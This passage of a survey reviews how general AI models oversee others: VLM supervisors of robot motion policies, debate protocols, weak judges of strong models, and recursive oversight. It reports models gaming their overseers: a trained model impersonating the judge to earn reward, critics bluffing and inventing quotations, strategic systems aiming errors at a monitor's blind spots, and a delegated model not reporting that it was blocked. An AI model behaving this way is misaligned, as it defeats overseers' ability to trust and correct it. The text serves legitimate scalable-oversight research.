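| Fold a towel | 29.0% | 47.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Open a cabinet | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 68.0% |
| Turn a cube purple side up | 52.0% | 23.0% | 30.0% | 88.0% |
| Cut a banana with a knife | 71.0% | 29.6% | 14.0% | 92.0% |
| Hang a mug on a holder | 46.0% | 59.0% | 80.0% | 69.0% |
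| Clear a table, largest object first | 80.4% | 18.0% | 18.2% | 93.2% |
| Erase written instructions, then follow them | 40.0% | 12.0% | 22.0% | 63.0% |

These are progress scores, not success rates. Grasping the cabinet handle counts as 40% and opening the door slightly counts as 70%, so an average of 68% doesn't mean the door opened fully in two out of three trials. The paper describes the five trials as "selected", so they may not be typical. Still, MAESTRO's lead on the cabinet and the last two tasks is too large to explain by a few lucky runs. It never called a VLA in these trials, so a VLM with separate perception and planning tools did better overall than specialists trained to produce the movements directly.

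MAESTRO also controlled a wheeled, four-legged robot with an arm. Its average progress ranged from 77% to 96% across four tasks, which included collecting toys and throwing a ball into a bin. There were no comparable systems to test it against.

### Tools with and without the harness

Shi and colleagues call the software between the VLM and its tools a harness, and tested it in two halves. The interface half bundles error-prone chains of tools into single calls and specifies when the VLM should use each one. The execution half handles replanning, returns visual feedback and manages shared resources such as the cameras. The table gives average progress on the cabinet, cube and banana tasks.

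| Version | Average progress |
|---|---|
| No added tools | 32.3% |
| Added tools, no harness | 33.0% |
| Added tools, execution half only | 34.0% |
| Added tools, interface half only | 59.3% |
| Added tools, full harness | 76.9% |

In the abstract for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning, Shi and colleagues wrote that adding the tools without the harness barely helped and could make the agent perform worse than it did with no added tools. In their latest revision, they write only that it "does not reliably improve progress". The milder wording fits the averages, since the tools alone gained 0.7 points. In the latest abstract, they also no longer claim that MAESTRO is the first competitive system of its kind, and they limit the comparison to the VLAs they tested.

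The harness does much more than check results, so not all of its effect can be credited to supervision. The half that contains the checking added only one point when combined with the tools alone, but 17.6 points once the interface was also in place. Presumably the VLM gained little from seeing that a grasp had failed until it could use its tools properly on the next attempt.

### How well the VLM judges success

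Human reviewers also compared 372 of the VLM's step-by-step judgements with videos of the trials. The step had succeeded in 206 cases, and the VLM recognised 204 of them. It caught 130 of the 166 failures, or 78%. In the break-even rule, s was therefore 0.78 and f, the false-alarm rate, was about 0.01.

The VLM was wrong in 22 of the 55 cases (40%) in which it declared a whole task finished, compared with 7.6% of the cases in which it judged an intermediate step complete. Mistakes at the end of a task are the worst because no later step can expose them. If the VLM wrongly reports that the robot has picked up a cube, the attempt to stack the cube may reveal the error.

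The trial logs also contain 63 steps that failed at first, 47 of which the VLM later classified as successful. This 75% recovery rate is probably a little high, because it relies on the VLM's own verdicts.

### Interrupting a policy while it runs

MAESTRO normally reviews a step after its code has run. When it calls π0.5 as a tool, it needs a faster check because π0.5 never stops by itself. About twice a second, a second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, uses the live image to answer a yes/no question about whether the step is complete, and stops π0.5 if it is. On the table-clearing task, adding π0.5 cut the average time from 11 minutes 18 seconds to just under five minutes. Progress was 94% with π0.5 and 89% without it, which is no real difference over five trials. π0.5 alone took 2 minutes 16 seconds but reached only 17% progress.

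*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) presents VoLoAgent, a system designed around interruption. Its supervisor, Claude Opus 4.6, has to monitor the scene, halt a movement that is going wrong, and redirect the robot, all while the world keeps changing. The paper calls these three tasks "physical orchestration".

Claude breaks the instruction into subgoals and usually starts π0.5 on the first. While the arm moves, Claude compares the current image with one from the start of the task, then either lets π0.5 continue, moves on to the next subgoal, or calls for recovery. During recovery, the arm holds still, and Claude can resume the movement if recovery wasn't needed, revise the plan, reword the instruction to π0.5, or switch to a separate tool for grasping or placing.

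In one simulated task, the robot had to put the leftmost of three fruits in a bowl and the rightmost in a bin. π0.5 reached for the wrong fruit. The supervisor interrupted it and called the grasping tool, which brought the gripper to the correct one, and π0.5 then completed the pick. The full system finished in 53 seconds, while π0.5 alone was still failing after 180 seconds.

The supervisor has to work much more slowly than the policy. The arm carries out 15 of π0.5's commands a second, but Claude checks the scene only once every five seconds, so 75 commands run between checks. Each call to a cloud VLM then takes about one to five seconds. If a cup starts to tip just after a check, the order to stop could arrive ten seconds later, after the cup has fallen. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VoLoAgent may miss fast failures and suggest adding a small, fast monitor on site. MAESTRO's second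 VLM took only a quarter of a second per check, but it answered a much simpler question.

Halting can also be dangerous. An arm bolted to a table can simply stop, but a walking robot that stops balancing falls over.

### What supervision added to the motion policy

Chen and colleagues tested VoLoAgent on 126 simulated tasks, three times each, and also replaced Claude with other supervisors. They counted the supervisors' errors in 90 of the runs and give the totals in a figure on their project site.

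| Supervisor of π0.5 | Tasks completed | Errors about whether a subgoal was complete | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.0% | 359 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0% | 176 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5% | 184 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 84 | 2 |

Even the weakest supervisor improved on π0.5 alone, whereas in CARE most untrained supervisors did worse than no supervisor. One possible reason, based on the break-even rule, is that π0.5 failed 87% of these tasks, so a supervisor that intervened badly had few successes to ruin. The supervisors also planned, which matters a lot when an instruction involves exceptions or the original order of a stack. No published comparison removes interruption while keeping the planning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from stopping the arm in time.

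As with MAESTRO, the most common errors were in judging completion. In one case the supervisor reported that an orange was in the bowl when it was outside. The supervisor's prompt may be partly responsible, because it tells the supervisor to assume that an object is in the right place if it can't tell when revising its plan.

On a real arm, VoLoAgent completed 18 of 42 attempts and π0.5 alone completed 6. A version of VoLoAgent with only the grasping and placing tools, and no VLA, completed 19. The experiment supports having a supervisor, but it doesn't show that the supervisor benefits from having a motion policy it can interrupt.

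### When looking is enough

In diagnosis, checking whether an answer is true takes much the same skill as producing it. In robotics, producing a movement and checking its result take different skills, so the domain gap can be enormous for the movement but close to zero for the result. For example, a VLM that could never send an arm 15 good commands a second can still recognize that the gripper is holding an orange instead of a lemon.

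General models have also begun to produce robots' movements themselves. Shi and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly, but its reasoning could take much longer than the motion it specified. For now, that delay is a good reason to leave movement to a specialist model, even where a general model could work it out.

This advantage depends on the outcome being visible, so it would disappear for some robots. A supervisor could see that a surgical robot had made a cut, but would need a surgeon's knowledge to judge whether the cut was in the right place. Even in household tasks, a camera will miss several things or show them too late.

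Contact force is one thing an image may not show. When MAESTRO tried to open a cabinet, it first pulled in a straight line and the door stayed shut. The VLM analyzed the recording and changed the pull to an arc around the hinge. The door began to move, but the handle slipped out of the gripper because the grip couldn't withstand the turning force, and it slipped again on the third attempt. An image taken just before either slip would presumably have shown the gripper closed correctly around the handle. The VLM then had the arm pull back and lift slightly to tighten the grip, and the door opened on the fourth attempt. The VLM learned about the force only from its effects, which was possible because the robot could try the cabinet again. Shi and colleagues chose this case because it began with their worst run, so it doesn't show how often such learning works.

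Hidden objects cause a different problem. While the wheeled robot was collecting toys, its detector never found a strawberry-shaped one, and the system reported that it had collected everything. The supervisor had no information about the missing toy, so it didn't search for it and got no image that contradicted the report. In another trial, the robot reached a bin but kept its camera pointing forward. The bin was too short to appear in the picture, although the VLM had earlier identified it as standing on the floor. A supervisor can fix this kind of error by moving the camera, but only if it detects that something may be missing from view.

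Finally, some steps can't be undone. A VLM can see that a banana has been cut in the wrong place, but by then it is too late to fix. MAESTRO often knocked over the holder while trying to hang a mug. Such steps have to be checked before the robot acts, as when MAESTRO draws a planned grasp on the image.

*ForkCast* (2026) takes this further by predicting the results of three choices: letting the VLA continue, moving the camera for a better view, or replanning the arm's path. A shared scoring model estimates the progress in each predicted result, and the system picks the choice with the highest score. On real robots it succeeded more often than the VLA alone, both in clear conditions and when the view was limited. However, the supervision depends on accurate predictions, so if the system fails to predict that a handle will slip, it will still approve pulling it.

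### Vesta: one model in place of several

MAESTRO and VoLoAgent both depend on several specialists. In *Vesta*, Bjorck, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that many such specialists are unnecessary, and that using separate models slows the system down and means an error in one can spread to the rest. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM, into a single model that reasons about scenes, locates objects, navigates and plans. Vesta is therefore specialized for robotics but more general than the models it replaces.

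They report that it beats an "oracle ensemble" by more than ten points. This hypothetical ensemble takes the highest score any rival got on each of the four abilities. The last row below is the average of the four scores.

| Ability | Vesta | Best rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about scenes | 68.7 | 64.8 (RynnBrain) | 3.9 |
| Locating objects | 69.9 | 69.4 (RoboBrain 2.5) | 0.5 |
| Planning the next step | 75.4 | 38.5 (RoboBrain 2.5) | 36.9 |
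| Navigating | 55.5 | 55.4 (InternVLA-N1) | 0.1 |
| Average | 67.4 | 57.0 | 10.4 |

Almost 90% of Vesta's lead comes from planning. Across the other three abilities, it is ahead by an average of 1.5 points. Bjorck and colleagues designed the planning test themselves and did not use it to compare Vesta with the memory specialists that the paper mentions elsewhere. The oracle chooses only one model per ability. An oracle that chose perfectly for each question, like the one Saha and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays, would be much harder to beat.

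A controlled comparison gives a better argument for a single model. Bjorck and colleagues trained the same base model, with the same total budget, on either the navigation data alone or the other robotics data alone. The navigation specialist reached its goal in 54.1% of test routes, compared with 55.5% for Vesta, which was trained on both. The other specialist also scored slightly lower than Vesta on its own tests, and each specialist scored zero on the other's tests. So combining the abilities did not reduce performance, though the gains were small.

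Vesta replaces separate models for perception and planning, but it doesn't move the robot. With a pair of real robot arms, it writes a subtask such as "pick up the green pear", and GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, turns the text and camera images into movement. In a simulation of a walking robot, Vesta marks points to walk to and a separate controller controls the steps. Like the medical system that worked without specialists, Vesta shows that a general model with the right support can take over some specialist jobs, but it doesn't show that robots can do without a specialist for motion.

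The real arms had to find an object without opening the same drawer twice, put a given number of fruits in a basket, and remember which candy was in a closed box. Across 20 attempts at each task, adding Vesta raised average success by 38.3 points over GR00T alone and by 25 points over GR00T with the original Qwen model as planner. GR00T has no memory of earlier events, so these tasks favour almost any planner that keeps a record. The researchers didn't test a team of specialists because they lacked robot time. Their results come from a version in which the control loop waits for each new plan, so the results don't show whether Vesta can plan fast enough to keep up with a moving robot.

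Vesta too has trouble detecting when a step is over. In the planning test, it was right 90.0% of the time when the robot should carry on with its current step, but only 68.1% when the robot should switch to the next. It tended to switch too early when given only past images and to carry on too long when given only a written record. On the real arms, however, GR00T caused most of the failed runs, either by moving badly or by not following Vesta's instruction.

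## Debate as an alternative form of oversight

A supervisor can often use a camera image to check a robot's work without being able to do that work. Debate aims to make similar checking possible on questions where looking isn't enough, by rewarding AI models for exposing each other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves.

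### How the game works

In debate, two models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a judge who may know far less than either model decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two models debate where to go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Because the debate follows a single line of argument, the judge has to weigh only the last point in dispute rather than everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali.

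The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and models that train by debating copies of themselves should learn to be honest. The judge's verdicts are the training signal. A trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

### A theorem with strong assumptions

Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the judge with H, a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. By itself, such a judge can solve only the problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can also handle the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. In a debate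 about a question q, the first model can force a win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, the model has an opening statement x₀ such that, for any reply x₁ from the opponent, it has a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably far more.

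Suppose two models debate how many primes there are below a certain 1,000-digit number. The judge could never count them, but one model can state the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They repeat this with each half picked. After about 3,300 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

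The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without error. Irving and colleagues did not expect real debates to meet these conditions. They also worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and that some arguments depend on concepts the judge lacks.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea in one experiment, with a small image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of a handwritten digit, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. Two rules helped the honest program. The liar had to name its false digit in advance (without this rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time), and neither program could misreport a pixel.

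### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can break a false claim into many parts so that at least one must be false but neither debater can find out which. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false, but to identify an interval where the claim fails, it would have to factor the number, which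 may be practically impossible.

Their protocol no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability p is too low (a = 1), too high (a = −1) or about right (a = 0). The prover's reward for the round is proportional to

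a(z − p),

where z is 1 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 if it is false. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the last round, human judgement supplies z. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws z from the estimator's own probabilities for the next layer of subclaims, so the prover profits by catching the estimator in an inconsistency.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and challenges the 90% estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from both sides.

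An honest prover can win only if it can answer all of its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A diagnosis that depends on ruling out 20 other diseases has a ρ of 20, because a mistake about any one of them would overturn it. With d layers of subclaims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). For two layers, that is 1/64 for the drug claim and 1/8,000 for the diagnosis, which is a very weak training signal.

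If an argument fails these conditions, the protocol may reject it even though it is true. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on these conditions, so the protocol errs in the safer direction. But that guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for every verdict. The proven bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each layer, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof that a good estimator exists uses a method that needs the right answers, so it doesn't show that training would find one. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem that had come from an earlier definition of stability. They have not yet reported any experiments with the protocol.

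### Judges who cannot see the evidence

In early debate experiments with language models, the judge had less information than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models were given a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge received the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

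Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. In these experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made model judges more accurate, while making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate. This is good evidence for using debate when a judge lacks a document but can trust quotations from it. It is weaker evidence for using debate when the judge has the document but can't understand it.

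*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, ran the experiment closest to a supervisor overseeing image specialists. Four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each answered questions about images. Whenever two of them disagreed, each defended its own answer. A text-only model judged the debate by reading their arguments and their descriptions of the image.

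| Model | Its own accuracy when it disagreed with another | Judge's accuracy after debate | Judge's accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 59.3% | 46.5% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 58.7% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 58.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 60.5% | 59.9% |

The large gains in the upper rows come partly from replacing a weak model's answers with those of a better opponent. In the last row, which is a harder test, debate beat always believing Qwen2.5-VL by 5.5 points but beat consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL by only 0.6. The judge was weaker than the debaters only in that it couldn't process images. With 32 billion parameters and training in step-by-step reasoning, it was probably better than they were at working through a college-level problem, which makes it more like a general supervisor than the weak judge of debate theory.

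Adhikari and Lapata also trained VLMs on the judge's written reasoning, and LLaVA-OneVision's average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 67.5% on question sets it had not been trained on. They acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead a blind judge by describing things that aren't in the image. If both debaters make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so no debate takes place.

### Judges with beliefs of their own

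A judge usually starts with an opinion, often that the AI is probably right. This seemed harmless in an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), where people chatting with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias*. On factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. People may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This helps only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

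Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, telling participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy where GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. With or without that guidance, they became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. A general model reviewing a specialist with a good reputation may well have the same bias, though these studies tested only people.

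In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome such beliefs. They chose little-known scientific and technical topics and had about half the judges start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

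Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which implies that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. This is a real improvement, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions it had not covered, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. A weighted vote among several human judges reached 65.3%.

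Model judges gained much less than people did, partly because they started near 85% and had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of similar model judges deliberated, a correct minority gave way more often than an incorrect one, which is more worrying for the hope that truth has an advantage. In diverse panels, an incorrect minority gave way more often.

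### When a critic helps

Some newer experiments let the judge see the whole problem and replace the second debater with a critic, which can agree or disagree with a proposed answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judge's F1 by 14 to 16 points in three pairs, although one of these gains halved under a simpler prompt. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

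The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism. In one pair where the critic did not help, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. It summarised the criticism instead of testing it, much as a supervisor defers to a tool. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so Elasky and colleagues suggest that one independent critique may be enough when no training is involved.

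Weak judges may also do better when models collaborate instead of competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These results come from only one pair of models.

### Training with debate

None of these experiments trained the debaters through repeated play to win a judge's approval, which was the original purpose of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and its reward r was the share of eight judge votes that accepted its answer. In the debate version, the same model also played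 a critic, which earned 1 − r.

Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By late in training, nearly all its solutions included commentary that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and remained stable. A model trained on the true answers peaked at 77.3%. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers can't tell when to stop training if they don't know the true answers.

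Debate needed restraints to work. Without a length limit, critics won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long criticisms, so Kenton and colleagues limited them to 150 words. They expect debate training to end in such exploitation unless designers prevent it. Even with limits, critics facing an especially weak judge invented quotations and bluffed. Instructing critics to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded them for attacking.

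### Compared with supervising specialists

| | General model supervising specialists | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the final judgement | The supervisor, which in some systems can give an answer of its own | The judge, who usually chooses between the debaters' answers |
| Incentives of the overseen models | No stake in each other's success | One wins only if the other loses |
| What the overseer sees | Usually the image and the specialists' outputs | The arguments, and in some versions the whole problem |
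| Whether the protocol trains the overseen models | Normally not | Yes by design, though most experiments leave this out |

Like the plant-disease supervisor under the rule that Sapkota and colleagues recommended, a debate judge can therefore choose a candidate answer but not add one. However, a supervisor's errors go directly into the answer a user receives, while a debate judge's errors affect what the models learn, and the judge may be absent when the user asks a question.

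Supervising a single answering specialist is closer to consultancy than to debate. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in that position, and so is GPT-5 when it reviews CARE's answering model. But consultancy's poor results don't directly apply here, because they come from consultants told to defend a wrong answer half the time, and a good specialist is wrong much less often.

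Disagreement between two specialist models exposes an error, but neither model looks for the flaw in the other's answer, and many couldn't describe it if they found it. In a debate, a model that only outlines organs would need a general model to argue for its outline, and the general model might not know why the outline is right.

### A CT scan as a debate

In the CT failure from CARE, GPT-5 relied on a false claim of its own and overruled a specialist's correct answer. As a debate, one model would defend the specialist's answer, another would defend GPT-5's, and a third with no knowledge of radiology would judge. Suppose the question is which organ contains a lesion, and the two answers are the liver and the right kidney. (These details are invented.)

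Three checks might be enough for the judge to reject GPT-5's answer. The judge could look in the system's log to see whether the claim about the kidney came from a tool or first appeared in GPT-5's own text. Software could count how many pixels of the outlined lesion lie inside the outlined liver. The judge could also spot a contradiction if the model defending the kidney answer had earlier placed the lesion inside the liver.

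If the dispute were about the outlines themselves, the judge couldn't tell whether the specialist had drawn the edge of the liver in the right place, or whether a dark patch was a lesion or a normal blood vessel. A debater could quote a textbook on how to tell lesions from blood vessels, and the judge could confirm the quotation, but someone would still have to decide whether the patch fits the description. The judge can read a pixel, as in the game with handwritten digits, but here doesn't know what it means. The sensible verdict would be that the debate hasn't settled the matter and a radiologist should look.

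One fault of the original arrangement was that GPT-5 both introduced the false claim and decided whether to accept it. Debate would remove this fault, but so could a separate reviewer.

### Mistakes and strategy

The most important difference between the two kinds of oversight is what they have to guard against. A segmentation model, which outlines structures in an image, makes mistakes but does not try to mislead. Its errors may come from blurred edges or an unfamiliar scanner, and they do not depend on who checks them. An overseer can therefore measure what share of past errors it catches and expect to catch a similar share in similar cases.

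That reasoning fails for a strategic system, meaning one that chooses its outputs for their effect on the overseer. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of one kind of error and 10% of another. If a specialist makes both kinds equally often, the overseer catches half of all errors. A strategic system that has learned about this weakness can make only the second kind, which lowers the overseer's catch rate to 10%.

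In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, for example, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits when it saw random pixels. When a liar helped choose the pixels, the liar's successes were concentrated on false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, where the judge was easiest to fool.

A model doesn't need a hidden plan to behave like this. The mathematics model trained by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 impersonated the judge without being told to, because doing so earned approval. A segmentation model trained on a supervisor's approval could likewise learn to draw convincing outlines instead of correct ones. The specialists in systems like CARE learned from labelled examples, so their training didn't reward them for exploiting their supervisor.

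Success with these specialists is therefore weak evidence that the same supervisor could control a strategic system. Failure is stronger evidence that it could not, since a supervisor that misses a badly placed outline would probably also miss one that a system had placed to deceive it.

Debate experiments come closer to the strategic case because many include a model that argues for a falsehood, though that model is following an instruction rather than pursuing an aim of its own. Kenton and colleagues went further by telling their models to mislead the judge and then training them through debate. The model that solved the problems soon ignored the instruction, apparently because solving them correctly was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and have not yet tried it on models that acquired deceptive behaviour through training.

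## Recursive oversight and weak critics

A debate judge has to settle the last disputed point alone, and in the CT example that required a radiologist. Recursive oversight gives the overseer AI assistants. The assistants answer smaller questions, the overseer uses their answers to judge something harder, and that judgement is used to train a stronger assistant for the next round.

### Iterated amplification

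*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that people cannot do or judge without help. The method starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that answers at random.

1. H takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. X answers the subquestion. After a few rounds of this, H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
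3. X trains to give that final answer directly, without the subquestions.
4. H repeats the process with the improved X and can now answer harder questions.

As long as H and several copies of X do slightly better than X alone, X always has something better to imitate. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H picks subquestions and combines the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which H, with X's help, also inspects X periodically during training.

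Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, with a short program in place of H. In one puzzle, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after a number of moves, such as 40. The program queries X for the item's position after 20 moves, then for its position after 20 more. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

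The puzzles favoured the method because the program could look up the answers to the smallest questions, such as where a single move leads, and those answers were always right.

### A medical question in pieces

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a lung tumour has grown enough since the last scan to count as progression, under a guideline that sets the limit at 20%. (These details are invented.) H might ask:

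- Which spot on the new scan is the tumour from the old one?
- How wide is the tumour on each scan?
- By what percentage has the width changed?
- Does the guideline apply to tumours of this size?
- Did both scans use the same settings?

If the widths are 20 and 26 millimetres, the tumour has grown by 30% and the answer is yes. A general VLM supervising specialists would plan in much the same way and send each question to a tool. But its specialists would be the same afterwards, whereas in amplification the final answer becomes a training example for the model that answered the subquestions. (CARE's trained supervisor did learn from its choices, but recorded correct answers determined its reward.)

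Amplification also assumes that someone can check the pieces. A person without medical training can check the arithmetic, the guideline and the scan settings, but not the tumour's width, because that requires telling tumour from healthy tissue. H could ask about the left and right edges separately, but each question would still require the same skill. Smaller pieces may even be harder to judge, since Chen and colleagues found that general models answered anatomy questions less accurately from a crop than from the full image. A specialist's perception of a lesion may not divide into pieces that a non-specialist can check. The smallest facts also come from a segmentation model, which can be wrong, rather than from a lookup as in the puzzles.

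Such errors add up. If the final answer needs all five subanswers, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the final answer is right 77% of the time. If each subanswer depended on five others of the same reliability, the figure would fall to 28%.

Whoever delegates a question may not learn how the answer was produced. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, one language model asked another to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked the second model, which didn't report this, so the first kept sending requests that failed in the same way. A supervisor faces a similar problem if a segmentation model returns an outline without indicating that the scan was blurred.

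### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method related to amplification that trains a model on ratings instead of training it to imitate answers. A user rates an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high predicted ratings. When the work becomes too hard for the user to rate alone, an agent trained earlier on an easier task helps. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ.

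In the tumour example, A₂ might write the full report on the two scans. Versions of A₁ would help the user rate the report by checking the measurements, summarising the patient's earlier scans and finding the relevant guideline.

The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for yes/no questions, where checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. They argue that the assumption holds again once the user asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. Many diagnoses are short answers like these, and an explanation helps only if the user can check its claims about the image.

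The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the report has missed a second tumour, A₂ is not penalized for leaving it out. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent divide up the evaluation and another look for gaps. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would grow or shrink when the next agent is trained.

### Supervision in use and in training

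GPT-5 supervises CARE during use by reviewing each answer before the user receives it. Amplification and recursive reward modelling supervise the model during training, after which it may work unsupervised.

A supervisor's mistakes can have very different effects depending on whether it is checking a model's outputs in use or training the model. Suppose it wrongly rejects one correct outline in ten. In use, this loses a tenth of the correct outlines, whether the mistakes are random or all involve small lesions. In training, the model can largely average out random mistakes, but if they all involve small lesions, it learns not to outline small lesions and repeats that error wherever anyone uses it.

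As in debate, training can teach a model to exploit its supervisor's weaknesses. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from an Atari game in which an agent was trained against a fixed reward model, and its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. They recommend collecting feedback throughout training to correct such loopholes in the reward model.

Supervision during training has practical advantages. Developers do it once, while using a supervisor such as GPT-5 at inference slows down every answer. They can also test the trained model before anyone relies on it.

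### Delegating subtasks to people

Nobody has run the full recursive process on medical images, but two studies have tested a single round of delegation with people. In both, the model split up the task and people worked on the pieces, the reverse of their roles in amplification.

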